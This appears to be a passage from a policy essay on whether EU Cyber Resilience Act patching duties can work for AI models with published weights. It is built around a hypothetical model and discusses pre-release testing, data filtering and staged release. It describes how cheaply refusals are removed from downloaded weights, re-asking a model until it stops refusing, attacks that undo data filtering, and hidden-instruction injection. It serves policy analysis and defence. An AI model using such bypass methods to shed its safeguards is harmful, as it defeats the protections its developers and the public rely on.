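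AI has probably shortened these times, though by how much is disputed. Rapid7 found AI playing an operational part in only 8% of the threat reports it tracked, with people still choosing the targets. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes how one person used several hundred AI agents to attack a print-management program at the end of August, through two flaws disclosed four days earlier. Starting from an empty workspace, the agents made their first break-in in under four hours. The security company GreyNoise counted 395 organisations reached by the campaign, half of them schools, across 48 countries. Ezra and Zhang were writing for a venture-capital firm with an interest in the market for defences, but even allowing for that, a school that installs patches once a month had little chance against the attack.

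Even an unpublished flaw may not stay secret for long. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw when he knew only roughly what it was about. The programmer could have exploited it well before the public patch.

### Machines that outlive their support

Some owners keep using a product after its maker stops patching it. Microsoft ended standard support for Windows 10 on 14 October 2025. Nine months later, Windows 10 still ran on 16.9% of Windows computers, according to Lansweeper, which sells software for tracking an organisation's devices. Hale (2026) reported in *Windows 10 still powers 1 in 6 PCs* that the average Windows 10 machine had around three times as many unpatched known flaws as the average Windows 11 machine.

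Some of those computers were protected. Microsoft offers extended updates for Windows 10 and lengthened that programme to 2027 (Okemwa, 2026, *Microsoft keeps Windows 10 alive longer*). When Okemwa asked Windows Central's readers whether they would stay on Windows 10 through 2027, 68% said they would. Readers who answer a poll on a technology site are not typical users, but they know what an update is for, so ignorance can't fully explain why people stay on Windows 10.

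*Des millions d'utilisateurs continuent d'utiliser Windows 10 sans patchs de sécurité* gives two reasons why people stay on Windows 10 without security patches. Some have computers that can't run Windows 11, and others don't want the AI features that come with it. The second group's objection fits the CRA's rule that manufacturers supply security updates separately from new features where they can. Price seems to persuade people whom warnings did not. By October, *Users are finally switching over to Windows 11* (Hale, 2026) attributed the renewed switching mainly to the rising cost of staying on Windows 10.

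### What the law assumes about the owner

The CRA deals with neglect by having updates install automatically by default, where that suits the product, unless the owner opts out. If WinRAR had worked this way, most people who never heard about the flaw would still have received version 7.13.

The European Union deliberately left large gaps in the CRA's default of automatic updates. According to the preamble, the default doesn't apply to products intended mainly as components of other products, or where users would not reasonably expect automatic updates, as in professional networks. In a factory or a hospital, an update that restarts a machine at the wrong moment can do more damage than the flaw it fixes. But the organisations that Verizon and Moody's measured are largely professional users, so the CRA's best tool against slow patching may not cover many of the places where researchers have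 found it.

If Osier's weights count as a product at all, the company could argue that the component exception covers them because it publishes them mainly for other firms to build into their own programs. It would then have no duty to give the weights an automatic updater, though a firm that put Osier into a consumer app would need one for the app.

Article 6 accounts for owners who ignore the patch. It allows a product on the market only if it meets the security requirements when the owner has installed and maintained it properly and "the necessary security updates have been installed". This is fair to the Brae's maker, which wrote the patch and sent it out but can't enter people's homes to install it. The rule also suits the law's purpose, because an owner who refuses the patch usually bears most of the risk.

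The same assumption gives an odd result when applied to a safeguard against misuse. If the law treated the weights as a product and a bypass as a vulnerability, Osier's company could publish a version that resists the bypass, and the law would then treat Osier as if everyone had moved to it. The company might be in full compliance while every copy that worried the legislators went on working as before. The rule would be working as written, but the person holding the copy would be the adversary.

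Another requirement supports the same conclusion. A product must protect its programs, settings and data against changes "not authorised by the user". For the Brae, this keeps burglars out. When somebody runs Osier on her own computer, she is the user who authorises changes, including the removal of a refusal. Forcing an update on her would be hard to reconcile with the rule, and deleting her copy remotely would be even harder.

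### Models that arrive with an updater

A developer may still be able to change a model that runs on a user's phone or laptop. Google's Chrome browser can download a small language model, Gemini Nano, and run it on the user's computer, for instance to summarise a web page without sending the text anywhere. According to Google's developer documentation, Chrome deletes the model if the disk gets too full, and it checks for newer versions and installs them automatically. In practice, Google therefore decides which weights are on the user's machine.

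Apple has used a software update to stop an on-device model from summarising some notifications. In December 2024, the BBC complained that a summary on Apple's phones had attributed a false claim to BBC News. The following month, Apple paused summaries for news apps through an operating system update, which did not require retraining the model. Anyone who hadn't installed the update continued to get news summaries that could be wrong.

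Most of the CRA's scheme works for models supplied this way. If the phone maker that installs a small Osier learns that the model obeys instructions hidden in text messages, it can send out new weights, add a filter, or switch the feature off until one of those is ready. The owner has no reason to object, because she is the target of the attack. As with other software, some owners turn updates off, some phones are too old for a larger model, and support eventually ends. New weights are also a large download, several gigabytes even for a small model, so the phone may not download them until an evening when it is idle and on Wi-Fi.

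An updater is less useful against an owner who wants to keep a flaw. The owner can disconnect the device, and someone with enough control over it can copy the model and run it elsewhere, as the 2026 security analysis of Apple's models showed. Few people have much reason to do this, because models small enough for a phone are generally much less capable than the large ones that companies publish for anyone to download. A person looking for dangerous help would do better to start with the large models.

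### A new version beside the old one

A company can't patch model weights that users have already downloaded, but it can publish a revised set. DeepSeek did this in May 2025 when it released R1-0528, an updated version of R1. The original version from January stayed online, and existing downloads did not change.

Some holders get new weights without asking for them. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, provides a standard program for loading them. When the program opens a model by name, it checks for changed files unless the user has chosen an exact version or is working offline. Osier's company could therefore replace the files under the existing name, and many programs would load the new weights the next time they started. But developers often give a revised model a new name, as DeepSeek did. Careful businesses also fix the exact version, because a program that accepts whatever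 appears under a familiar name would also accept a poisoned model from a thief who took over the company's account.

Replacing weights is also more work than installing a software patch. The legal software firm that fine-tuned Osier on contracts would have to repeat that training on the new version and test the result again, because it has no reliable way to transfer the fix from the new weights to its own.

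Many holders chose a downloadable model so that its provider could not change it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists among the benefits of such models that they offer a dependable base "that providers can't change or deprecate". A hospital that has spent months checking one version would consider that reliability. A patching duty would therefore often apply to copies whose holders did not want them updated.

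Old versions stay in use for a long time. OpenAI published GPT-2 in 2019, and Hugging Face still counted millions of downloads of it a month in 2025, when far better models of the same size were free. Download counts exaggerate use because automated systems fetch the same file repeatedly, but those systems were still set to use a six-year-old model.

Developers also build new models from their copies. Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, announced in April 2025 that developers had put more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face. Many must be trivial variants, such as versions compressed to fit a smaller computer. But each is a separate file that a new Qwen release does not change, and nobody knows how many others people keep on private machines. A derived model also does not have to come with a list of components or any other record of the model it was built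 from.

The CRA lets manufacturers keep public archives of earlier versions if they clearly inform users of the risks of unsupported software. This provision fits old weights fairly well. Researchers need old models to repeat earlier experiments, so there is a case for leaving the first Osier online with a warning. The warning would help a business that downloaded the file by mistake, but it would also help anyone looking for the weaker version to identify it.

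### When a developer takes a model down

Withdrawing a model is the strongest step a developer can take after release, but it does not remove the copies users already have. In April 2024, a team at Microsoft published a model called WizardLM-2 and removed it about a day later, explaining that it had left out a required test for toxic answers. Other people had copied the weights by then and soon put them back on Hugging Face. Nobody had shown that WizardLM-2 was especially dangerous, so its return mattered little.

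The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 had been public for almost two years when the company Runway deleted it from Hugging Face in August 2024. Programs that fetched the model by name stopped working, though users could fix them by switching to a copy that volunteers had uploaded to the same site. The deletion did not affect anyone who had already saved the file.

A takedown can still be worthwhile, because people who would have come across the model by chance may not look for a mirror, and businesses will hesitate to build on a file from a stranger. However, according to AISI, a developer who publishes weights permanently loses the ability to withdraw the model, monitor its use, control who has access to it, and improve its safeguards as people discover weaknesses.

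Copies that can't be withdrawn may still become less dangerous over time. Once better models are available, an old one gives criminals less of an advantage, and attackers will mostly switch to the newer ones. This helps somewhat in cybersecurity, where defenders patch the flaws that an older model could find, though the figures on patching suggest they do so slowly. It helps much less with weapons, because instructions for making a nerve agent remain usable.

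### How little it costs to remove a safeguard

Many holders can also alter their copies cheaply. In 2023, researchers reported removing the refusals from the 13-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 while keeping its general abilities. By 2024 the work had become faster. Volkov removed the refusals from the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 in about a minute on a single graphics processor, and from the 70-billion-weight version in half an hour. De Gregorio cites Volkov's results as evidence of how easily people can modify a downloaded model.

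Meta reported using 6.4 million processor-hours to train that larger model. Undoing its refusals took about half an hour on one processor, roughly one thirteen-millionth of the training time. The processors were not identical, so the ratio is approximate, but no plausible correction would make the removal expensive. Renting one such processor for half an hour costs a few dollars at most, so a holder could remove a developer's improved refusals for about that much. Safeguards built to resist removal may raise the price, but a developer has to build them in before release.

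Holders may not need to spend even a few dollars to get past a model's safeguards. When AISI tested recent models with released weights, the safeguards did little to hinder it. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a cybersecurity task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. AISI tested only cybersecurity, where attack and defence are hard to tell apart and developers may have trained few refusals. Models may refuse more firmly to help with weapons.

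The dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how differently developers can respond to the same weakness in a model they host and in one that users have copied. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 until a new classifier was ready. It found that Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same software flaws and write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. Moonshot has published the weights of other models in the series, starting with Kimi K2 in July 2025. Anthropic did not state whether K2.7's weights are public, and the name alone does not establish that they are.

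Besides K2.7, the comparison also draws on GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download. Claude Opus 4.6 also wrote the demonstration in Anthropic's tests, and AISI found that GLM-5.2 performs about as well as Opus 4.6 on narrow cybersecurity tasks, four months after Opus 4.6 came out. Nobody seems to have given GLM-5.2 the task from the Amazon report, but it is a fairly safe inference that it could write the demonstration too. If a government had objected to that ability in GLM-5.2, no classifier or order to its developer could have removed it from copies people already had.

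As Anthropic argued, Fable 5's flaw was less serious because other models had the same ability. But if even one of those models is downloadable, it was already too late for anyone to withdraw that ability.

### An example with 100,000 copies

Suppose people hold 100,000 copies of Osier's weights (all numbers here are invented). People who intend to misuse the model hold 2,000 of the copies, and ordinary users hold the rest. The company publishes a new version that corrects two faults. The old version obeyed instructions hidden in documents, which let strangers steal the holder's files. It also helped with a weapon when someone phrased the request a certain way. Eighty percent of the ordinary users install the update, but none of the people who intend to misuse the model do.

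| | Hidden instructions, which harm the holder | Help with a weapon, which harms others |
|---|---|---|
| Copies where the fault matters most | 98,000 | 2,000 |
| Of these, copies updated | 78,400 | 0 |
| Copies left with the fault | 19,600 | 2,000 |
| Reduction | 80% | 0% |

For the first fault, this would be an excellent result by the standards of ordinary software, because it cuts the number of ordinary holders whom strangers can rob from 98,000 to 19,600. Even if only 26% of ordinary users updated, which is the share of catalogued flaws that the organisations in Verizon's data had fully fixed, more than 25,000 holders would be safer, though 72,520 copies would remain exposed.

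Uptake among ordinary users makes no difference for the second fault. Even if it rose from 80% to 99%, there would still be 2,000 old copies that could help someone with a weapon. The share of copies updated would therefore be the wrong measure of success for a regulator to use. The number of old copies might even grow, because anyone who has one can pass it on.

Some people in the second group may still update by accident, because they load the model by name and get the new weights. Others may want the new version because it writes better code or makes fewer mistakes, so a company could bundle its repaired refusals with improvements that everyone wants. This works with ordinary software, where people often accept a security fix to get a new feature. It fails here because the holder can keep the old copy, and she can remove the new version's refusals for a few dollars. If she removes them,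 the company will have given her a more capable model without refusals.

Using the figure of 2,000 also assumes that everyone in the group is equally dangerous. Most people who want a model without refusals probably want it for fiction or adult content, or because they dislike being lectured. A handful might be capable of serious harm, and they are the least likely to have installed an update.

### Misuse that the developer never sees

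A company that serves a model can notice misuse because the requests pass through its computers. De Gregorio points out that developers who release a model's weights cannot see how people use it, and that a user who runs the model privately can disable any watermark and avoid having the activity recorded. This makes it difficult to trace an attack back to the model used in it.

This matters for the CRA because its reporting deadlines start when the manufacturer becomes aware that someone is exploiting a flaw. The Brae's maker can learn of a burglary from a customer or a security company. If somebody gets a dangerous answer from a private copy of Osier, only that person knows, and he has no reason to report it. A duty that starts when the developer becomes aware of such misuse will therefore seldom take effect, and when it does, the harm will usually have already happened.

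Outsiders sometimes find out, as they did when GreyNoise's account of the August attack on print servers became public. It revealed that the attacker's agents ran on a cheap model with released weights. Under the CRA, the attack would set a reporting deadline for the maker of the print-management program. The model's developer would have nothing to report, because the model did what the attacker asked, except that the agents ignored his list of 28 countries to avoid.

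Some duties don't depend on seeing misuse. A developer may learn of a bypass from its own tests of the weights or from researchers' reports, long before a criminal uses it. But it can't learn how many people are using the bypass or what for, which it would need to know to decide how urgent a repair is. Osier's company could watch bypass attempts on its served model and guess that people try the same things on their own copies. The guess would be least reliable for the people the company most wanted to know about, since anyone with something to hide has a good reason to prefer a private copy.

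A law could in principle require released models to report back on their use. But anyone holding a copy could disable the reporting, just as they could disable a classifier, and someone planning an attack would do so. The requirement would also undermine what AISI counts as one of the real benefits of released weights, that users can run a model privately without sending data back to its provider. A hospital that chose a downloadable model to keep patients' notes off other companies' servers would lose that privacy.

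### Holders that do update

A defender of patching duties could reply that the example counts the wrong thing, because many people who use a model with released weights never hold a copy. They use it through a company that downloaded the weights and runs them on its own servers, and the largest models need more expensive hardware than most individuals own. Such a company has a reputation to protect and staff whose job is to keep its systems current. If it installs the new version of Osier, all its customers get it.

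The update looks much better when we count people instead of copies. Suppose that 300 of the 78,400 updated copies belong to hosting companies with 10,000 customers each, so that those copies serve three million people. Some of these customers will want help with a weapon, and for them the repair works exactly as it would on a served model, because the hosting company holds the copy and they don't. To get around it, they would have to find a careless host or obtain the hardware and run the weights themselves. Renting a suitable machine is not hard for a skilled person, but plenty of people who would type a dangerous question into a website would not go that far.

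This is a good argument, and the best one, for requiring developers to keep repairing weights they have released. It shows that an update can restore a safeguard against misuse when the person holding the weights is not the person who would misuse them, but the update puts no new obstacle in the way of the 2,000.

How much it achieves depends on whether these companies update, and figures comparable to Verizon's are hard to find for model weights. The evidence from software is discouraging. The organisations Verizon studied had security staff and faced flaws that threatened their own business, yet they left most of the catalogued flaws at least partly unfixed. A host whose customers ask for weapons advice may suffer less from the fault than a firm whose files are being stolen, so it may have less reason to hurry. But a host runs a few models in one place, which is easier to manage than thousands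 of office computers, and it can put a filter in front of the old weights while it tests the new ones.

Companies that build the model into other products will probably be slower to update. Once the legal software firm has fine-tuned and tested the new Osier, it still has to release an update to its own program, which the law offices must then install. If the firm took six weeks and the offices took Verizon's median of 43 days, a typical office would be exposed for about twelve weeks after Osier's developer had done everything a patching duty could require. Everyone in that chain has a reason to complete the update if it fixes the hidden-instructions fault, but very little reason if it fixes only the weapons fault, since few lawyers would ask the software about nerve agents.

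## Duties that could replace patching for released weights

A repair that Osier's company publishes next year will reach the hosting companies and law offices that want it, but not the people who keep a copy to misuse it. To affect those people, a duty has to apply before the company publishes the weights or fall on someone other than the person holding the copy.

### Testing the model an attacker would make

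A law could require developers to remove a model's safeguards, train it further on dangerous subjects, and decide whether to publish its weights based on what the altered model can do. Developers usually test a model in the form they intend to release, with its refusals in place. That is the wrong version to test if the weights will be published, because anyone can then remove the refusals for a few dollars.

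Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model using a method that Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker with skilled staff and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train it much further. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. They then trained one version to answer biology questions with the help of a web browser, and another to solve hacking exercises.

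They compared the biology version with o3, a served OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below "High" capability, the level at which a model meaningfully helps novices create known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four tests and did worse on the other three. The hacking version hardly improved on the original gpt-oss, and neither model could break into any of the simulated networks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the altered model did not reach High capability in either field. The company also examined how much the release would add to what people could already download, and found that another open model already scored at or near the altered model's level on most of the biology tests.

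The tests show that a developer can do this work and base a decision on it, but they don't establish an upper limit on the danger. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and most of their tests used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones. They also did not restore the biology documents that OpenAI had left out of the original training, which a determined attacker might do. OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome, because it was assessing a product it wanted to release.

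A further weakness is that a developer can test its weights only with the tools that exist at the time, and people keep building better ones. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) built a program for finding software flaws around a very small model of 1.2 billion weights. The full program found all nine flaws they had planted in a piece of software. Without the hand-built parts, the model found none that the researchers could confirm by making the software crash.

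One answer is to leave a safety margin. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) propose treating an open model as dangerous at a lower level of measured capability than a served one. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.2, wrote the framework together. They also want developers to repeat the tests after any material change to the training data, the methods, the model's tools or the form of release. But they don't quantify the margin, so a developer could choose one that its own model happens to satisfy.

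The CRA already requires a manufacturer to assess a product's risks before selling it. Testing altered weights would extend that assessment to the modified versions that other people will predictably make.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer that finds a danger in these tests needs a way to reduce it that survives release. Refusals do not survive release, and methods that try to make a trained model "unlearn" a subject have not done much better. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading unlearning methods. Several research groups have therefore turned to the training data, on the theory that knowledge a model never acquired is hard to revive.

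The best-known test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers drew a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on biology that could be relevant to weapons, then flagged any training document that contained at least two of the terms. In the full version of the filter, a small classifier then selected which flagged documents to remove. In a stricter version, the researchers removed every flagged document, about 8.4% of the documents in the main training set. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. They then trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without the filters.

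The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on questions about the withheld biology and about as well on other subjects. The researchers then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the withheld material over 10,000 steps. The filtered models still resisted, whereas attackers had consistently undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopedia text, the other safeguards quickly stopped working, but the filtered models learned no more of the withheld biology. The legal software firm that trains Osier on contracts would therefore be unlikely to restore dangerous knowledge by accident.

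Some later results are stronger still. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Its largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, was as weak at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. For whole-document removal, the fraction was about one thirtieth. Filtering also worked better as the models grew, which is encouraging because the dangerous models are large. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went beyond filtering and trained a model to be bad at the unwanted subject while it learned everything else. An attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text to bring this model up to the level of an unfiltered one as to do the same to a model that had only been filtered.

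These multiples apply to a very low starting price. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, withheld viral proteins from models that analyse proteins, then restored the lost ability by fine-tuning. The computing cost about $80 even for their largest model. They estimate that reversing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable training text.

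That condition may be the main obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands, and they expect good data to be the bottleneck. They note that the harmless dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to produce. A collection of truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble, though nobody has measured how good it would need to be. Only one person has to assemble it, because that person can publish the retrained model for everyone else.

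It is also unclear whether filtering itself produces the resistance. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, attacked the published *Deep Ignorance* models. With little compute, they could rewrite the weights so that the model gave the same answers but learned faster. This closed most of the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models. Their attacks were short and they ran each only three times, so the filtered model might still hold up better under longer attacks. But the result rules out a simple legal test, because a developer can prove it left the data out without proving that the safeguard is hard to remove.

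Partial filtering of training data may achieve nothing. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets before it trained gpt-oss, yet Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a comparable model whose data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. A duty to filter should therefore specify a result that the model must meet when tested after an attack, rather than only requiring developers to make an effort.

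Even good filtering leaves several problems unsolved. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool might. Adding another safeguard helped, but none of their defences held when someone both fine-tuned the model and supplied such text in the prompt. They also suspect that filtering works only for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, and not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply. If so, it is poorly suited to cybersecurity, because finding a flaw takes largely the same knowledge as writing and repairing code. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from obeying instructions hidden in a document.

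A government that can require developers to remove information about nerve agents from training data can also require them to remove information about a massacre. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that data filtering allows the targeted suppression of any information somebody deems unwanted. A law could reduce this danger by limiting the required filtering to a few listed technical subjects and requiring developers to publish their filtering criteria, though not the removed documents.

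### A served period before the weights

A developer can also offer a model through its own servers first and publish the weights later. In August 2026 Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, which it said was better than its predecessor at finding and exploiting software flaws. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reported that the weights would follow two weeks later, once the company had done more safety evaluation. Vetted security partners took part in that evaluation, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai's page for *GLM-5.3* now explains how to run the model locally.

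Tse and colleagues present this release as an example for others, though some of them work for Z.ai and so have an interest in it. They describe the order of events but don't report what the partners found or whether Z.ai changed anything as a result. The case shows that a commercial developer will accept a short delay, but it is not yet evidence that the delay prevented any harm.

Serving a model for a period before releasing its weights could help in two ways. The developer can see which bypasses people try and retrain the model while a fix still reaches every user. Defenders can also use the model to search their own software for flaws before attackers get a private copy. Two weeks is very short for this second purpose. The organisations in Verizon's data took a median of 43 days to finish patching a flaw, so a typical organisation that found one on the first day would still be exposed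 for about a month after the weights came out.

Serving the model also gives no information about attacks on its weights, because customers cannot alter the weights. Serving can therefore supplement malicious fine-tuning but not replace it.

The preamble to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) offers a loose precedent: it lets a manufacturer release unfinished software to gather feedback, after a risk assessment and for no longer than the testing requires. A rule for weights could similarly list the questions a developer must answer while offering the model only as a hosted service, before publishing the weights. The rule would also need to let the developer or an authority cancel publication if the answers are bad, because otherwise it would only delay the release.

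Small developers might struggle to comply. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) suggested publishing research papers first, then an API, and the weights only once people understand the model's safety better. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also recommends that developers plan for staged release, but points out that controlled access requires continuing investment, monitoring and infrastructure. Osier's company already runs an API and could withhold the weights for three months at little expense. A university that has never served a model to the public would probably have to find a company to host it.

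### Companies still within reach

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot control the people who hold copies, but an authority can still easily find several businesses between the developer and those people. The table lists the duties a law might place on each of these businesses and on people who publish altered models.

| Who | A possible duty | Who can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting site | Remove altered copies of the most dangerous models and keep the original's warnings attached to the rest | People who share files privately or through another site |
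| Cloud provider | Check who rents enough computing power to run or retrain a large model, and act on reports of misuse | People with their own hardware |
| Firm that builds the model into a product | Test and filter the whole product, and repair it when someone finds a flaw | People who use the bare weights |
| Person who alters the model and republishes it | Test the altered version's safeguards first | People who publish anonymously or keep the copy private |

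Tse and colleagues regard hosting platforms as the place where oversight happens after release, but they report that restrictions on a model's use often disappear when someone uploads an altered version. Terms that users must accept before downloading can also fail to reach later users. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes an open model whose download page records each user's agreement to an acceptable-use policy. That record might help an investigator, but the model's Apache 2.0 licence lets the user pass the files to someone who has agreed to nothing. Even people who accept the terms may break them. *Beyond the Binary* mentions allegations that Meta's open models were used for military purposes despite an explicit ban in the licence.

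Duties on cloud providers would have the most effect on very large models. According to Tse and colleagues, running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which limits direct misuse mainly to well-resourced groups. But they add that one such group can remove the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users. A cloud provider would have to catch the group during the one job that removes the safeguards.

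The CRA already requires firms that build a model into a product to remedy flaws in every component, which is most of what a workable rule needs. This duty could also cover safeguard bypasses if the law counted them as vulnerabilities. It would then restrain the firms' customers, who use the model but don't have its weights.

Riegler and colleagues would extend responsibility to anyone who builds and controls a program around a model and can foresee what it will do. They argue that the AI Act's categories, such as provider and distributor, don't clearly cover that person. Their results with a small model support the argument, since nearly all of its ability to find flaws came from the surrounding program. A security company that sells such a program could reasonably be required to assess it. A criminal who builds one will not submit an assessment, so this duty would mainly affect careless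 businesses.

The CRA's rule on substantial modification is a natural starting point for regulating people who alter models, but it would need changing. It does not cover a hobbyist who posts an unrestricted Osier for free. One passage in the preamble also treats a change as substantial only if the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee it. A developer that tests its model with the safeguards removed has foreseen that somebody will remove them. The better the developer does its own duty, the more easily the person who removes the safeguards can argue that the change was not substantial. A rule for models should treat the removal of a safeguard as substantial whether or not anyone foresaw it.

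Those who modify a model in good faith should also have a light duty, which is to test its refusals before shipping a product. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets weakened a model's refusals, so the legal software firm may have damaged Osier's without knowing it. If Osier's developer published a standard set of test requests with the weights, the firm could run the tests in an afternoon.

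### Advisories without a patch

A developer that cannot repair existing copies can still tell the people who have them what is wrong. The CRA's preamble says manufacturers should do this whether or not a product updates automatically. A file of weights has no interface, so a notice would have to appear on the download page and in a small accompanying file that programs could display when they load the weights. The notice would list the affected versions, the known weaknesses and any workaround.

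Such a notice would help the hospital that runs Osier on patients' notes, but it would do little against a weapons bypass beyond alerting hosting companies that they need a filter.

The harder task is to reach people who use altered versions under other names. Tse and colleagues describe methods for inferring which base model a variant comes from, and a project to map public models into a searchable atlas. A hosting site could use these to put the Osier notice on the pages of thousands of derived models, too many for CERT/CC to list by hand. Someone determined to hide a model's origin can defeat the methods, but a business that wants security notices has no reason to hide it. Owners of copies on private machines would still miss the notice unless they looked for it.

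If a developer stated when support would end, businesses would know how long it will answer reports, test for new weaknesses and publish workarounds. Some people would keep using the model after that date, just as many computers still run Windows 10 after its support ended. The date would mainly help firms choose a model. If Osier's page listed five years of promised notices and a rival's page listed none, a firm could take that into account.

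The law would need to set a minimum support period for companies, since they could otherwise end support a month after release. An unpaid developer could reasonably state at the outset that it offers no support. Giving this notice costs nothing, and a firm that builds on the model would then know that it has to make any repairs itself.

### Protecting the likely targets

Stronger defences protect the targets of misuse whichever model the attacker uses. Tse and colleagues make these defences part of the decision to release, so a model that is acceptable in a society with strong defences can be unacceptable in one without them. Their examples include compulsory checks on orders for synthetic DNA, AI-assisted detection of cyberattacks, and teaching people to recognise misinformation. De Gregorio adds faster intelligence-sharing between governments and companies about AI-driven attacks.

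Nobody could have repaired or withdrawn the attacker's model in the August 2026 attack on print-management servers, but a school that had fixed the two known flaws in the print software would have been safe from those break-ins. The CRA may therefore do more to reduce AI misuse through its duties on makers of thermostats and print software than through any duty it places on model developers.

Slow patching weakens this defence, and biological defences have different gaps. A DNA supplier that screens orders can refuse a dangerous sequence regardless of who or what designed it, but the buyer can then look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

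It would also be unfair if schools, hospitals and taxpayers had to pay for protection against models that somebody else released. The developer would be passing on the cost, as makers of insecure products do. This is no reason to neglect the defences, but it is an argument for making large developers contribute to them.

### When publishing the source helps

The CRA's preamble suggests that manufacturers consider publishing a product's source code when support ends, which is sensible for the Brae. If its maker publishes the code in 2036, a volunteer can repair a flaw discovered in 2040, and owners will be glad to install the fix.

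Suppose Osier's company retires a served version and follows the same advice by publishing that version's weights. The hospital that spent months validating this version can keep using it. Outsiders can train it to ignore instructions hidden in documents, and the hospital will want their improved version. Openness therefore works as the preamble intends when a flaw harms whoever holds the weights.

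Publishing a retired model's weights weakens safeguards meant to stop the holder from misusing them. Retiring the model without publishing it would end all misuse of that version, but publication gives every would-be attacker a permanent copy without the classifiers and account checks. A volunteer could still train stronger refusals into the model, but anyone who wanted help with a weapon would use the original weights instead.

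The preamble also offers a narrower option that suits such a model better. A manufacturer can give its source code only to businesses that commit to continuing the security work, under contracts that forbid them to publish it. Osier's company could give the retired weights to a hosting company on those terms. The hospital would keep its validated version, running on the hosting company's servers, and the hosting company could maintain the safeguards around it. The hospital would lose the privacy of running the model on its own machines and would have to trust the new host not to lose the weights.

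### Whether release should require stricter proof

Most of these duties depend on how much a developer should have to prove before it publishes a model's weights. The two sides disagree about this, but they have more in common than their conclusions suggest.

Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are released. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that this makes every step before release more important. Tse and colleagues conclude that thresholds should be lower for open models, because the usual ways of correcting a mistake are gone. Defenders of open release accept that it is irreversible, but they say that withholding a model has drawbacks too, because some research never gets done and hospitals must send their data to somebody else's server.

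The sides disagree about what to compare the model with. Under the marginal-risk argument, which Tse and colleagues attribute to Kapoor and others, a release adds little danger if it only duplicates what people can already get easily. Blocking a model protects almost nobody if an equally capable one is already on thousands of machines. OpenAI relied partly on this argument for gpt-oss. Its comparison with rival models, if anything, overstated the danger gpt-oss added, since Wallace and colleagues did not give the rivals the same malicious training.

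The best reply, which Wallace and colleagues make themselves, is that a series of releases, none of them a clear jump, could carry open models to a dangerous level. If each of ten releases were 5% more capable than the one before, every developer could truthfully call its own addition small, but the last model would be 63% more capable than the starting point (1.05¹⁰). A regulator can avoid this by also setting an absolute limit, or by comparing each model with what was available on a fixed date, but either limit is useful only until somebody beyond the regulator's reach exceeds it.

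Defenders of openness also argue that releasing weights allows outside scrutiny, and *Deep Ignorance* is a good example. O'Brien and colleagues published their models, so Rosati's group could attack the weights directly and discover that the safeguard was weaker than it had seemed. Outsiders could not have done that through an API. Advocates of stricter proof can answer that the discovery did not repair any downloaded copies, and that a developer could get much of the same benefit by giving selected researchers full access to the weights before release. However, the developer would then choose its own critics.

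De Gregorio makes the strongest argument about burdens. He argues that broad liability rules, such as those in California's failed SB 1047 bill, and duties to monitor a model's use weigh most heavily on open developers, who cannot see what users do. Such rules implicitly favor companies that keep their models closed. This objection is strong against monitoring duties but weaker against duties to test a model before release, when the developer still has full control. A company that can afford to train a frontier model can generally afford to test it against attacks before release, and Tse and colleagues propose only light requirements for models well below the frontier.

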